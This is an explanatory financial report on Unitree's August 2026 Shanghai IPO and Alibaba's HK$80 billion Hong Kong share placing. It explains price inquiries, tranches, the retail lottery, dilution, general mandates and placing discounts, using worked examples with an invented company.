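# China's AI fundraising in August 2026: Unitree's Shanghai IPO and Alibaba's Hong Kong share placing

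## What did Unitree and Alibaba raise in August 2026?

In August 2026, two Chinese companies raised a total of about $11 billion by selling new shares to pay for artificial intelligence and robots. Unitree, which makes walking robots, raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) in Shanghai through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, raised HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) in Hong Kong through a placing, a sale of new shares to selected investors by a company that is already publicly traded.

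The terms in the table come from Unitree's issuance announcement in the China Securities Journal (2026) and Alibaba's pricing announcement filed with the Hong Kong exchange.

| | Unitree | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Applications August 10, first trading August 19 | Price set August 23 |
| Venue | STAR Market, Shanghai Stock Exchange | Hong Kong Stock Exchange |
| Type of sale | IPO | Placing |
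| New shares sold | 40,446,434 | 710,000,000 |
| Price per share | 150.80 yuan | HK$112.70 |
| Gross proceeds | 6.10 billion yuan | HK$80.0 billion |
| Part of the enlarged company sold | 10.00% | 3.57% |
| First trading reaction | Up | Down |

Alibaba raised about eleven times as much money as Unitree for a much smaller stake, because Alibaba is a far bigger company. At the prices the new investors paid, Unitree was worth 61 billion yuan, or roughly $9 billion, and Alibaba about HK$2.24 trillion, or $286 billion. Unitree's shares closed their first day of trading 460% above the offer price (Liu and Zhang, *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*, 2026), while Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell 8.5% on the Monday after the weekend sale (Caixin, *Alibaba's $12 Billion Share Sale to Fund AI Push Sends Stock Lower*, 2026).

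FinanceAsia, a trade publication on Asian capital markets, covered both deals in *China's AI buildout bolstered by Unitree’s IPO, Alibaba's issuance* (Chu, 2026). Chu reported that AI fundraising in China had "gathered pace over the last week" as the country's technology giants compete with American firms. The article is dated August 21, but Alibaba first announced its placing on August 23, so FinanceAsia evidently updated the page afterwards.

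Two share sales in one month are weak evidence that the pace of fundraising has changed, and they fell close together partly by chance. The Shanghai exchange had accepted Unitree's application on March 20, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and the August dates followed from that process. Alibaba's placing, by contrast, surprised the market, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026).

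In the summary line, Chu also asks how much appetite investors have for humanoid robots and whether the market for mainland Chinese shares can widen its investor base. Some 9.78 million accounts applied for Unitree's shares, which the company told Liu and Zhang was a record for the STAR Market. That is weak evidence of a wider investor base, because members of the public could apply only if they already held Shanghai-listed securities, according to Unitree's July 31 notice (Unitree, 2026). Some people may have bought shares in order to qualify, but most applicants were probably already in the market.

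### The two companies

Unitree, founded in 2016 and based in Hangzhou in eastern China, makes four-legged and humanoid robots, along with many of the motors, controllers and sensors inside them. It sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to prospectus figures reported by China Daily. The prospectus also puts its share of the world's humanoid shipments in 2025 at 32.4%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Most of the sales are for research, according to Gordon's *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (2026), though television viewers in China know the robots better for their synchronised dancing at the Spring Festival Gala. Revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.70 billion yuan ($252 million) in 2025. Despite this very fast growth, Unitree is still too small to be a technology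 giant, so FinanceAsia's phrase fits only Alibaba.

This report counts Unitree, a robot maker, as an AI company because AI controls its robots. The industry calls AI that runs machines in the physical world embodied AI, and Unitree plans to spend part of its proceeds on developing such models. The letter to investors in Unitree's prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), ends with an invitation to help achieve artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), which Wang Xingxing, the company's founder and chairman, calls humanity's ultimate dream.

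Alibaba is older than Unitree. It went public in New York in 2014, in what was then the largest IPO in history, and added a Hong Kong listing in 2019, according to Maples Group, its Cayman Islands lawyers. Its main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing, which means renting out computing power and software over the internet. It also develops Qwen, one of the most popular families of AI models in China. AI has become the biggest driver of Alibaba's revenue growth while e-commerce stagnates, according to *Alibaba shares slide after US$10.2 billion AI share sale* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. The company now describes itself as "focused on AI + Cloud and commerce".

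Alibaba plans to spend all of the net proceeds on what it calls full-stack AI, which covers its chips, computing infrastructure, models and applications. Alibaba is also one of Unitree's backers, according to Gordon.

### How an IPO differs from a placing

Heron Pumps, an invented company, has 900 shares. Its founders own them all, and nobody else can easily buy one. To fund a new factory, Heron creates 100 new shares and offers them to the public at 10 yuan each. This is its IPO. Heron receives 1,000 yuan, less fees. The public now owns 10% of its 1,000 shares, and all the shares that holders are free to sell can trade on an exchange.

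The company is paid for each share only once, when it first sells it. If someone buys a Heron share for 50 yuan the next morning, the 50 yuan goes to whoever sold it. Unitree likewise received 150.80 yuan a share, regardless of the price at which the shares traded on August 19.

The money from a share sale goes to whoever sells the shares. If one of Heron's founders had sold 100 existing shares in the IPO, the founder would have received the 1,000 yuan, and Heron would have had nothing for its factory. Both Unitree's IPO and Alibaba's placing consisted entirely of new shares, so the companies kept everything except the costs. Unitree expected costs of 182 million yuan, about 3% of the total, which left 5.92 billion yuan. Alibaba expected to keep HK$79.7 billion after costs of less than 0.5% of the total. Alibaba's percentage must be lower partly because its deal was so much larger, but an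 IPO also takes more work than a placing.

Two years later, Heron raises more money through a placing. Its shares now trade at 20 yuan, and investors can look up the price and the accounts, so it doesn't need to market itself to the public. Its banks call a few large funds and sell them 40 new shares at 18 yuan each. Heron receives 720 yuan, and the funds get a discount for taking a large block at short notice.

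Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by placing new shares in Hong Kong. Its banks agreed to find at least six investors, all outside the United States, or buy the shares themselves. Alibaba signed the agreement on August 23 and set completion for August 26, whereas Unitree needed five months to get from an accepted application to its first day of trading. *Alibaba Completes HK$80 Billion Placing of New Shares in Hong Kong* (2026), by Simpson Thacher, one of Alibaba's law firms, describes the deal as the largest "primary follow-on offering" by any Hong Kong-listed company, meaning a sale of new shares by a company that has already had its IPO.

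### Dilution

New shares reduce the percentage of the company that each existing holder owns, which investors call dilution. Suppose one of Heron's founders holds 90 shares. Those shares are 10% of the company before the IPO, 9% after it, and 8.65% after the placing, although the founder has sold nothing.

A shareholder whose percentage falls does not necessarily lose money. At the IPO price of 10 yuan, Heron was worth 9,000 yuan before the sale and 10,000 yuan after it, because it now had 1,000 yuan of new cash. The founder's stake was worth 900 yuan either way. The placing did cost existing holders a little, because the new shares were sold at a discount. Heron was worth 20,000 yuan at the market price and took in 720 yuan, so each of the 1,040 shares should now be worth 20,720 ÷ 1,040, or 19.92 yuan. Existing holders lost only 0.08 yuan a share, or 0.4%, because just 40 shares were sold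 at the discount.

The founder should worry more about what Heron does with the cash. If Heron earns 1,000 yuan a year, the placing cuts profit per share from 1 yuan to 0.96 yuan until the new money starts to earn something. Profit per share stays down if Heron spends the money on a bad factory, but a good enough factory would leave every existing holder better off, even with a smaller percentage of the company.

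According to Alibaba's filing, the American fund manager BlackRock had an interest in 1,008,689,355 Alibaba shares. If it neither bought nor sold any, its holding would fall from 5.26% of the company to 5.07%. The filing also says that the 710 million new shares equal 3.70% of the shares that existed before the deal and 3.57% of the total after it. The 3.57% figure is comparable to Unitree's 10%, which also counts the new shares in the total.

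### A-shares, the STAR Market and ADSs

Unitree sold A-shares, which are shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in yuan on a mainland exchange. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares trade in yuan as well as Hong Kong dollars, but they are not A-shares because Alibaba is legally a Cayman Islands company and the Hong Kong exchange is not a mainland one.

Unitree listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. The exchange examines each application, and the national regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), then registers the offering. Unitree, which gives some of its shares more votes than others, chose one of several entry tests, which requires an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan. At the offer price, the company was worth 61 billion yuan.

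Alibaba trades in New York as American depositary shares (ADSs), which a bank issues against ordinary Alibaba shares it holds. ADSs are priced in dollars, and each represents eight ordinary shares. On August 21 an ADS closed at $119.34, which equals HK$116.95 per ordinary share at Alibaba's exchange rate of HK$7.8399 to the dollar. The placing price of HK$112.70 was 3.6% below this, the discount Alibaba listed first in its announcement. Most news reports gave 8.4% because they compared the placing price with the Hong Kong closing price on August 21.

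### Oversubscription

An offer is oversubscribed when investors ask for more shares than the company is selling. The usual measure is the number of shares applied for divided by the number on offer. If Heron offers 100 shares and investors apply for 5,000, the offer is 50 times subscribed. Orders for Alibaba's placing came to $28 billion, according to the Reuters report, or about 2.7 times the size of the deal. In Unitree's IPO, institutions bid for 2,760.67 times the shares initially set aside for them, after invalid bids and the highest-priced bids were excluded.

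Institutions bidding for Unitree had reason to ask for far more shares than they wanted. They had to pay only for what they were allotted, two days after applying, and they knew they would get a tiny fraction of what they asked for. Their bids added up to 71.46 billion shares, though Unitree has only 404 million in total, including those that were never for sale. The bids therefore don't show that investors wanted Unitree a thousand times more than Alibaba.

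## How did Unitree sell its shares in Shanghai, and who applied for them?

Unitree sold 40.4 million new shares at 150.80 yuan each to three groups of buyers. Strategic investors, including the AI company DeepSeek and China's social security fund, bought a fifth of the shares and agreed to hold them for at least a year. Institutions such as mutual funds got the largest part, and their bids guided the price. Members of the public entered a lottery for the rest. Institutions and the public each applied for thousands of times as many shares as they were offered, but these multiples greatly overstate the money behind the applications.

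### The timetable

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application on March 20. On April 1 the industry's self-regulatory association picked the company at random for an on-site inspection, according to Robot Today's *Unitree's IPO Review*, but this can't have delayed it much. The exchange's listing committee approved the IPO on June 1, after 73 days, a record according to China Daily's *China's Unitree clears STAR market listing review in record 73 days* (2026). The CSRC announced on July 2 that it had registered the offering, which gave Unitree 12 months to sell the shares (China Daily, *Unitree gets regulatory nod for landmark IPO*, 2026). Unitree announced the launch on July 30 (China Daily, *Unitree Robotics to launch STAR Market IPO*, 2026), and its shares were trading within three weeks.

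| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| July 31 | Unitree publishes the offer documents and starts meeting institutions |
| August 5 | Institutions bid in the price inquiry; deadline for strategic investors to pay |
| August 6 | Unitree and its underwriter agree on the price |
| August 7 | Unitree publishes the price and presents itself to the public online |
| August 10 | Institutions and the public apply for shares |
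| August 11 | Lottery for the public |
| August 12 | Successful applicants pay |
| August 14 | Unitree publishes the final results |
| August 19 | Trading begins |

CITIC Securities, a large Chinese investment bank, was the underwriter. It ran the sale and agreed to buy any shares that successful applicants failed to pay for. It was also the sponsor, which means it vouched for Unitree's application.

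### The price inquiry

In a price inquiry, institutions state how many shares they want and at what price, and the company then sets a single price. Only professional investors, such as fund managers, insurers, securities firms, qualified foreign investors and the larger private funds, could bid under Unitree's offering rules, which the China Securities Journal (2026) printed on July 31. Most bidders also had to have held an average of at least 60 million yuan in Shanghai-listed shares over the previous 20 trading days, including 6 million yuan on the STAR Market. Each institution had to file its own research report beforehand, with a valuation model and a suggested price or range, and then bid in line with it.

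An institution bids separately for each fund or account it manages. A total of 367 institutions entered bids on behalf of 12,161 accounts on August 5, at prices from 15.20 to 154.88 yuan. (The lowest bid may have had a misplaced decimal point, since many others were close to 152 yuan.) Unitree and CITIC Securities then removed bids in three steps, described in the issuance announcement in the China Securities Journal (2026).

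| Bids remaining | Accounts | Shares bid for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bids | 12,161 | 73.74 billion |
| After removing invalid bids | 12,141 | 73.67 billion |
| After removing the highest bids | 11,689 | 71.46 billion |
| After removing bids below 150.80 yuan | 11,052 | 67.78 billion |

The invalid bids came from 20 accounts that had failed CITIC's document checks or belonged to investors barred from buying. The rules bar parties connected to Unitree or its underwriter, among others.

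The STAR Market's rules then required Unitree to discard the highest bids, up to 3% of the shares bid for. It removed every bid above 152.94 yuan and the smaller bids at exactly 152.94, which together made up 2.99% of the shares bid for. The 452 accounts that made these bids could not buy any shares in the IPO, even through the public lottery.

The remaining bids had a median of 152.39 yuan and a share-weighted average of 152.15 yuan. Unitree and CITIC set the price slightly below both, at 150.80 yuan, which excluded another 637 accounts that had bid less. The other 11,052 accounts then had to apply on August 10 for all the shares they had bid for, at that price.

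Every buyer pays the same price, so without the rule on high bids, a fund that wanted shares could bid far above the others and still pay what they paid. With the rule, it has to guess what the others will bid. Suppose a fund thinks shares in Heron Pumps are worth 14 yuan but expects the IPO price to be about 10 yuan. If it bids 14, it may fall into the top 3% and get no shares. If it bids 9.50, its bid will probably be too low. Its best bid is slightly above 10 yuan, close to what it expects others to bid, so its own valuation hardly matters.

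The bids for Unitree's shares look very much like the result of such guessing. About 92% of the shares in the valid bids fell between 150.80 and 152.94 yuan, a range of 1.4%. It is hard to believe that more than 300 institutions independently arrived at such similar values for a fast-growing robot maker. Estimates published before Unitree announced the price were also much lower. Zheng (2026), in *宇树科技8月7日网上路演 定价与估值受关注*, expected a price of over 100 yuan, and so did the investment banks in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Zheng divided the 4.20 billion yuan Unitree wanted to raise by the 40.4 million shares on offer, which gives 104 yuan a share. The median bid was 47% above that.

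The median is therefore a poor measure of the most that institutions would have paid. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on August 19, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

### The price ceiling

Unitree's price also had to be compared with a ceiling, which was the lowest of four figures. Two were the median and weighted average of all the remaining bids. The other two were the same measures for a group of institutions that Chinese regulators favour, made up of public mutual funds, the social security fund, pension funds, insurers and qualified foreign investors. The second part of the issuance announcement in the China Securities Journal (2026) gives all four figures.

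| | Median | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All institutions | 152.39 yuan | 152.1538 yuan |
| Public funds and similar institutions | 152.43 yuan | 152.2667 yuan |

The ceiling was therefore 152.1538 yuan, and Unitree priced its shares 0.9% below it.

A company may price its shares above the ceiling, and the standard summary table in the announcement has a line for the percentage by which it does so. The CSRC's underwriting rules then require a special notice, before applications open, that justifies the price and warns investors of the risk. On ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, an affiliate of the sponsor must also buy some of the shares if the price is above the ceiling, according to another company's offering notice in the China Securities Journal.

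On the STAR Market, a subsidiary of the sponsor has to buy shares whatever the offer price, so Unitree and CITIC had less reason to keep the price below the ceiling. They published a special risk notice anyway, because other measures made the price look high. They also had little to gain from a slightly higher price, since Unitree would have raised only 55 million yuan more at the ceiling and was already raising 1.9 billion yuan more than its planned projects required.

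Because the ceiling is calculated from institutions' bids, it restrains prices less when they bid what they expect others to bid rather than what they think the shares are worth. It then mostly keeps the company's offer price close to their shared guess.

### A price-to-earnings ratio of 219

At the offer price, Unitree's price-to-earnings ratio (its market value divided by its yearly profit) was 219.23, compared with an industry average of 38.56 over the month to August 5. Dividing Unitree's market value of 61 billion yuan by 219.23 gives a profit of 278 million yuan, but many press reports put its 2025 profit at about 600 million. *Unitree Robotics Opens Subscriptions for Shanghai IPO* (Huang and Hu, 2026), for example, gives 591 million yuan.

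Both figures are correct. Unitree's 2025 net profit was 278.21 million yuan including non-recurring items, which are gains and costs outside its normal business, and 590.75 million yuan without them. These items therefore reduced the year's profit by 313 million yuan. In 2024 they raised profit from 78 million yuan to 95 million, according to Zheng.

The announcement gives four versions of the ratio, because it also calculates each one with the number of shares before and after the IPO.

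| 2025 profit used | With 364.0 million shares, before the IPO | With 404.5 million shares, after the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 590.75 million yuan, without non-recurring items | 92.92 | 103.25 |
| 278.21 million yuan, with them | 197.31 | 219.23 |

The headline figure is the most cautious of the four versions because it uses the lower of the two profits and the number of shares after the IPO. The profit per share is 278.21 ÷ 404.46, or 0.688 yuan, and 150.80 ÷ 0.688 is about 219. Using the lower profit normally stops a company from making its shares look cheap with a one-off gain, such as a subsidy or the sale of a building. In Unitree's case, a one-off cost made the shares look more expensive.

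If those costs don't recur, 103 is the better guide to what investors were paying for Unitree's ordinary business. That is still 2.7 times the industry average. But the average is a poor comparison, because the official classification puts Unitree in "general equipment manufacturing" with pump makers like Heron.

Unitree and CITIC also compared the company with UBTech and Dobot, two robot makers listed in Hong Kong. Neither of those made a profit in 2025, so the comparison used the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by yearly revenue. Unitree's was 35.89, against 19.37 for UBTech and 20.12 for Dobot. Two companies are a very small sample, and Unitree, unlike them, was profitable. Still, the offer price was high by every measure in the announcement, and the special notice warned that the shares could fall below it.

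### Three tranches and a clawback

Unitree divided the shares into a strategic tranche, an institutional tranche for bidders in the price inquiry, and a retail tranche for the public. Chinese announcements call the institutional tranche "offline" and the retail tranche "online". The retail tranche was small at first, but strong public demand triggered a clawback, which moved shares from the institutional tranche to the retail tranche.

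| Tranche | Shares before clawback | Shares after clawback | Final part of the IPO | Value at the offer price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | 8,089,286 | 8,089,286 | 20% | 1.22 billion yuan |
| Institutional | 25,886,148 | 22,650,148 | 56% | 3.42 billion yuan |
| Retail | 6,471,000 | 9,707,000 | 24% | 1.46 billion yuan |
| Total | 40,446,434 | 40,446,434 | 100% | 6.10 billion yuan |

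The size of the clawback depends on how many times the public oversubscribes its original tranche. Up to 50 times, no shares move to the public tranche. Between 50 and 100 times, 5% of all the shares outside the strategic tranche move, and above 100 times, 10% do. The public applied for 8,288.82 times its tranche, so the clawback was 10% of 32,357,148 shares, or 3,236,000 after rounding up to a multiple of 500.

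The retail tranche grew by half as a result. It would have grown by the same amount if the public had applied for only 101 times the shares on offer to it. Institutions still received more than twice as many shares as the public. They were allotted 0.0334% of the shares they applied for and the public 0.0181%, according to the allotment results in the China Securities Journal.

Mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, foreign investors and similar institutions applied for 85% of the shares that institutions sought. The rules put them in a separate class, but their success rate was barely higher, at 0.03342% against 0.03339% for the rest. The rest included many private funds that trade by computer model. According to *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* (2026), the ten private fund managers with the largest number of successful accounts were all of this kind and had 1,473 accounts between them.

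### The strategic investors

Strategic investors agree in advance to buy at whatever price the inquiry produces, without bidding themselves, and in return they get far more shares than they could expect in the other tranches. Unitree's strategic investors had to pay by August 5, the day before the company set the price, and CITIC later refunded the excess. They were the only buyers who paid before they knew how many shares they would get. The third part of the issuance announcement in the China Securities Journal (2026) lists their allotments and lock-ups, the periods in which they may not sell.

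| Investor | Shares | Million yuan | Lock-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National social security fund, three portfolios | 933,402 | 140.8 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek | 933,399 | 140.8 | 36 months |
| Kunlun Capital, part of the state oil group CNPC | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Investment arm of the state-owned China Southern Power Grid | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital, part of the state-owned China Telecom | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
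| Shanghai Qishan, a Tencent vehicle | 903,290 | 136.2 | At least 12 months |
| CITIC Securities Investment, the sponsor's subsidiary | 808,928 | 122.0 | 24 months |
| Employee plan 1 | 1,356,100 | 204.5 | 12 months |
| Employee plan 2 | 444,297 | 67.0 | 36 months |

The social security fund and the three state-owned groups together took 45% of the strategic tranche. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, was already a shareholder. Its investment vehicle must hold the new shares until 12 months after the IPO or 36 months after Tencent first acquired Unitree shares, whichever is later.

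Unitree could choose companies that might become customers, do research with it or help it find buyers for its robots. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company known for its low-cost AI models, qualified as a research partner. DeepSeek also accepted a lock-up three times as long as the minimum.

Some of these purchases are weak evidence of confidence in Unitree. CITIC's subsidiary had to buy shares because the STAR Market requires the sponsor's group to invest in the IPO, so that it loses money if it has overpriced the shares. For an IPO of more than 5 billion yuan, it must buy 2%. The employee plans, which 171 managers and staff had signed up to join, bought as many shares as their limit of 271.5 million yuan allowed. But they were buying at the IPO price in a year when new STAR Market shares had risen by an average of 466% on their first day, according to Gasgoo's *19,414 Winning Numbers, Unitree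 Robotics Announces Lottery Results*. Given such gains, even someone with doubts about robots might accept a one-year lock-up. DeepSeek's acceptance of a three-year lock-up is stronger evidence of confidence.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also took part in the institutional tranche, through two large quantitative fund managers he controls, High-Flyer and Jiuzhang. They received the biggest allotment of any private fund group, according to *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布*. The offering rules barred strategic investors from also bidding in the price inquiry, but evidently the ban did not cover separate companies with the same owner.

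### The lottery

To enter the lottery, members of the public needed permission to trade on the STAR Market and average holdings of at least 10,000 yuan in Shanghai-listed securities over the 20 trading days to August 6. They could apply for 500 Unitree shares for every 5,000 yuan of these holdings, up to 6,000 shares.

An investor who held 60,000 yuan of Shanghai shares could apply for the maximum of 6,000 Unitree shares. The exchange gave applicants one lottery number for every 500 shares they applied for, so this investor got 12 consecutive numbers. The 9.78 million accounts that applied received about 107 million numbers. On August 11, Unitree and CITIC drew the winning endings in front of a notary. Numbers ending in 3426 or 37390, for example, won. There were 19,414 winning numbers, each for 500 shares.

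Each number had a one in 5,526 chance of winning, the 0.0181% given in the official results. The investor with 12 numbers had a chance of about one in 460. Nobody could win twice, because the winning numbers were all at least 75 apart and no account had more than 12 in a row. So 19,414 accounts won, or one in every 504.

A winner had to pay 75,400 yuan, for 500 shares at 150.80 yuan each, by the end of August 12. This was more than the 60,000 yuan of shares an investor needed to hold to get the maximum number of entries. Retail shares had no lock-up, so the winner could sell as soon as trading began.

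Gasgoo calculated that a winning applicant would make about 351,800 yuan if Unitree rose 466% on its first day, the STAR Market average. With a one-in-460 chance of winning, an application was worth roughly 760 yuan on that assumption. Applying was free, so anyone who qualified had a good reason to do it, whatever they thought of humanoid robots. One winner in Chengdu, quoted in *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布*, admired Unitree and thought well of the robot industry, but still planned to sell every share and buy a Xiaomi car.

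The small number of shares on offer was also a major reason for the low success rate. When the memory-chip maker CXMT sold shares shortly before Unitree, 4% fewer accounts applied, but the success rate was 26 times as high.

### How much money was behind the applications?

At the offer price, the public applied for 8.1 trillion yuan of shares and the institutions for another 10.2 trillion. The total was about $2.7 trillion, or 3,000 times what Unitree raised. Neither group had to pay when it applied.

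Members of the public could apply for shares without having the money to pay for them. An investor who held 5,000 yuan of other shares could apply for 75,400 yuan of Unitree shares, 15 times as much. To get all their lottery numbers, the applicants must have held at least 536 billion yuan of Shanghai-listed securities. That is one-fifteenth of what they applied for, and most of them surely did not plan to sell all those securities to buy Unitree shares.

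The average account applied for 5,482 shares, or 91% of the 6,000-share limit. Most people seem to have applied for as many shares as the rules allowed, as expected when a large application costs no more than a small one. The figure of 8,288.82 times is therefore a much better measure of how many accounts applied than of how badly each investor wanted the shares. If every account had applied for the full 6,000 shares, the figure would have been 9,072 times.

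Institutions faced stricter rules. An account could bid for at most 12.5 million shares, and its bid could not be worth more than its total assets. If they all followed the rules, the accounts that applied for 10.2 trillion yuan of shares had at least that much in assets between them. But most of those assets were already in other investments, and the same assets could support a full-size bid in each later IPO.

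The average successful account applied for 925 million yuan of shares and received 309,000 yuan worth. The institutions' multiple of 2,760.67 also slightly overstates demand at the offer price because it includes bids below 150.80 yuan. Without those bids, demand was 2,618.30 times the original tranche.

A member of the public who wins shares in IPO lotteries but fails to pay for them three times in 12 months may not enter another lottery for the next six months. An institution that doesn't pay can lose its right to bid. The final results in the China Securities Journal show that institutions paid for all their Unitree shares and the public failed to pay for only 8,734. CITIC bought these for 1.3 million yuan, less than 1% of its underwriting fee of 141 million yuan.

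In total, institutions and the public applied for 18.3 trillion yuan of shares and paid for 4.9 billion yuan. Demand at 150.80 yuan a share clearly exceeded 4.9 billion yuan, but the applications don't measure by how much.

Anyone who still wanted shares had to wait until August 19 and buy from a holder who was free to sell. Existing shareholders could not sell for at least 12 months, and each institution had to keep a tenth of its allotment for six months. These restrictions and the strategic investors' lock-ups left a free float of 30.1 million shares, or 7.44% of the company.

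## How did Alibaba sell HK$80 billion of shares in a weekend, and who bought them?

Alibaba skipped most of the steps that took Unitree five months because its shares already had a market price and its shareholders had authorized the board in 2025 to issue new ones. On Sunday, August 23, the company announced the placing and agreed on a price with its banks, and the sale closed that Wednesday. Sovereign wealth funds and other long-term investors reportedly got about 40% of the shares. Their orders did not cover the whole issue, so Alibaba also needed other investors, probably including many hedge funds.

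### From the first phone calls to the closing

Before a large placing, banks often ask a few big investors in confidence whether they would buy and on what terms. Bankers call this market sounding. Hong Kong's market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC, 2023), says it is an established practice that can help banks find the right price.

An investor who hears of a coming share sale could sell before everyone else does. The SFC's guidelines against this took effect in May 2025, according to *Hong Kong SFC’s Guidelines for Market Soundings to take effect* (2024), a summary by the law firm Charltons. Under them, a bank should contact as few investors as it can, close to the launch and outside trading hours. It must follow an approved script, and it can't identify the company until the investor agrees to keep the information confidential.

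Alibaba trades in both Hong Kong and New York, and on a weekday both exchanges are closed at the same time for only two periods of about five and a half hours each. Over the weekend, both were closed from 4 a.m. on Saturday, Hong Kong time, until 9:30 a.m. on Monday, which gave the banks much longer to call investors.

Some investors very probably got calls about the deal before it was announced. Reuters' *Alibaba launches $10 billion Hong Kong share placement to fund AI spending* (2026) quotes unnamed people who said Alibaba increased the size of the deal after investors had ordered more than enough shares. But Alibaba's first public announcement already said HK$80 billion, so any increase must have come earlier. Orders also exceeded the shares on offer less than an hour after the launch, according to 人民财讯's *阿里新股配售定价112.7港元 中东、欧洲、亚洲主要主权基金参与认购* (2026). It would be hard to raise $10 billion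 that quickly on a Sunday from investors who weren't expecting a call.

| Hong Kong time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Friday, August 21, 4 p.m. | Trading ends in Hong Kong |
| Saturday, August 22, 4 a.m. | Trading ends in New York |
| Sunday, August 23, before 5 p.m. | Alibaba announces a placing of HK$80 billion, without a price |
| Sunday, August 23 | Alibaba and its banks sign the placing agreement at HK$112.70 a share |
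| Monday, August 24, before trading | Alibaba announces the price |
| Wednesday, August 26 | Closing: buyers pay and Alibaba issues the shares |

The Sunday afternoon time comes from *Alibaba is raising $10.2bn and spending all of it on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which went online at 4:59 p.m. Hong Kong time.

Alibaba and its four lead banks (CICC, HSBC, Morgan Stanley and UBS) negotiated a price between themselves, based on the market price, whereas Unitree had asked thousands of accounts to name one. A term sheet seen by Reuters, which briefly summarized the deal, offered 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each. Investors who received it only had to decide how many shares to order.

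### What the banks promised

In the placing agreement, the lead banks promised to buy any shares they could not sell to investors. Three more banks, Barclays, Citigroup and J.P. Morgan, helped with the sale.

This promise could have cost the banks a lot of money. Alibaba sold each share for HK$112.70 and expected to keep HK$112.19. The difference of HK$0.51, or about HK$362 million for the whole deal, had to cover the banks' commission and all other expenses. If the banks had found no buyers, a fall of just 0.5% in the share price would have cost them more than they earned, so they presumably signed only once they had the orders.

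The agreement also set conditions that applied until Wednesday. The Hong Kong exchange had to approve the new shares for trading, and the banks handling the placing could withdraw if, for example, a major exchange suspended trading, a government ordered banks to close, a rating agency downgraded Alibaba's securities, or a "material adverse change" made the placing impracticable. They could waive any condition except the exchange's approval.

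The conditions that Alibaba listed do not include an ordinary fall in the share price. By midday on Monday, the shares were trading at HK$111.00, below the placing price, according to Reuters (Wu, Shen and Hall, 2026), but the sale still went ahead. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, announced its part in the deal on August 26, and Maples Group confirms that the placing closed and raised the full HK$80 billion.

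The new shares carry the same rights as the existing ones, including the right to later dividends. No buyer could be a connected person, such as an Alibaba director, and the company expected none to become a substantial shareholder.

Alibaba also agreed not to issue more shares until November 24, 90 days after the closing. The ban covered convertible bonds, options and anything else that could turn into new shares, and Alibaba couldn't announce plans to issue any of them. It could still issue shares under its existing staff share schemes, and the lead banks could consent to other exceptions. Without this promise, Alibaba might have sold another large block at a lower price a few weeks after investors paid HK$112.70.

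Alibaba's lock-up therefore differs from those in Unitree's IPO, which stop shareholders from selling. The placing announcement sets no lock-up for the buyers, so a fund that received Alibaba shares on Wednesday could sell them that day.

### Why shareholders didn't have to vote

A placing dilutes existing shareholders, who usually can't buy the new shares. Charltons' *Tightened Hong Kong listing rules on capital raisings by listed issuers* explains that Hong Kong companies therefore generally need shareholder approval for a placing.

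Shareholders can approve a placing in two ways under the exchange's listing rules, HKEX's *Chapter 7*. They can vote on a particular placing, or they can give the board a general mandate, which is advance permission to issue shares up to a limit. The same chapter also lets a company place more shares of a class that is already listed without publishing a listing document. Alibaba's sale had no equivalent of Unitree's prospectus.

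Alibaba's shareholders approved a general mandate at their annual meeting on September 25, 2025, allowing the board to issue up to 1,907,598,428 shares, or 10% of the total at that time. The exchange's rules allow up to 20%. Alibaba had issued no shares under the mandate before August 2026, and the placing used 37% of it.

The shareholders had therefore approved a maximum number of shares 11 months before the sale, without knowing the price, the buyers or what the money was for. This allowed Alibaba to sell the shares within a weekend. A vote on this placing would have required a shareholder meeting, which would have made plans for a large sale public weeks in advance.

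About 1.2 billion shares remained under the mandate, worth HK$135 billion at the placing price, but Alibaba probably could not have issued them. A general mandate lapses at the next annual meeting unless shareholders renew it, according to HKEX (2010). If Alibaba held its annual meeting in September again, the old mandate lapsed before the 90-day bar ended.

The exchange also limits the price. Its Rule 13.36(5), quoted in Charltons' *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Publishes Two Listing Decisions On Rights Issues*, forbids a company to sell shares for cash under a general mandate at a discount of 20% or more to a benchmark. The benchmark is the higher of two prices:

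- the closing price on the date of the placing agreement
- the average closing price over the five trading days before the announcement, the agreement or the setting of the price, whichever came first

The average stops a company from waiting for a day when its share price is low and measuring the discount from that price. The only exception is for a company in serious financial trouble that needs an urgent rescue.

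Alibaba signed the placing agreement on a Sunday, when there was no closing price, so it used Friday's close in New York. The five-day average price there was higher, at HK$123.80, so the new shares had to be priced above 80% of that, or HK$99.04. Alibaba's price was well above this limit. At HK$99.04, it would have had to issue about 98 million more shares to raise the same amount.

### One price, three discounts

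Besides the discounts of 3.6% and 8.4% that appeared in news reports, Alibaba gave a third figure, 9.0%.

| HK$112.70 compared with | Price per ordinary share | Discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York close on August 21 | HK$116.95 | 3.6% |
| Hong Kong close on August 21 | About HK$123 | 8.4% |
| Average New York close over five days to August 21 | HK$123.80 | 9.0% |

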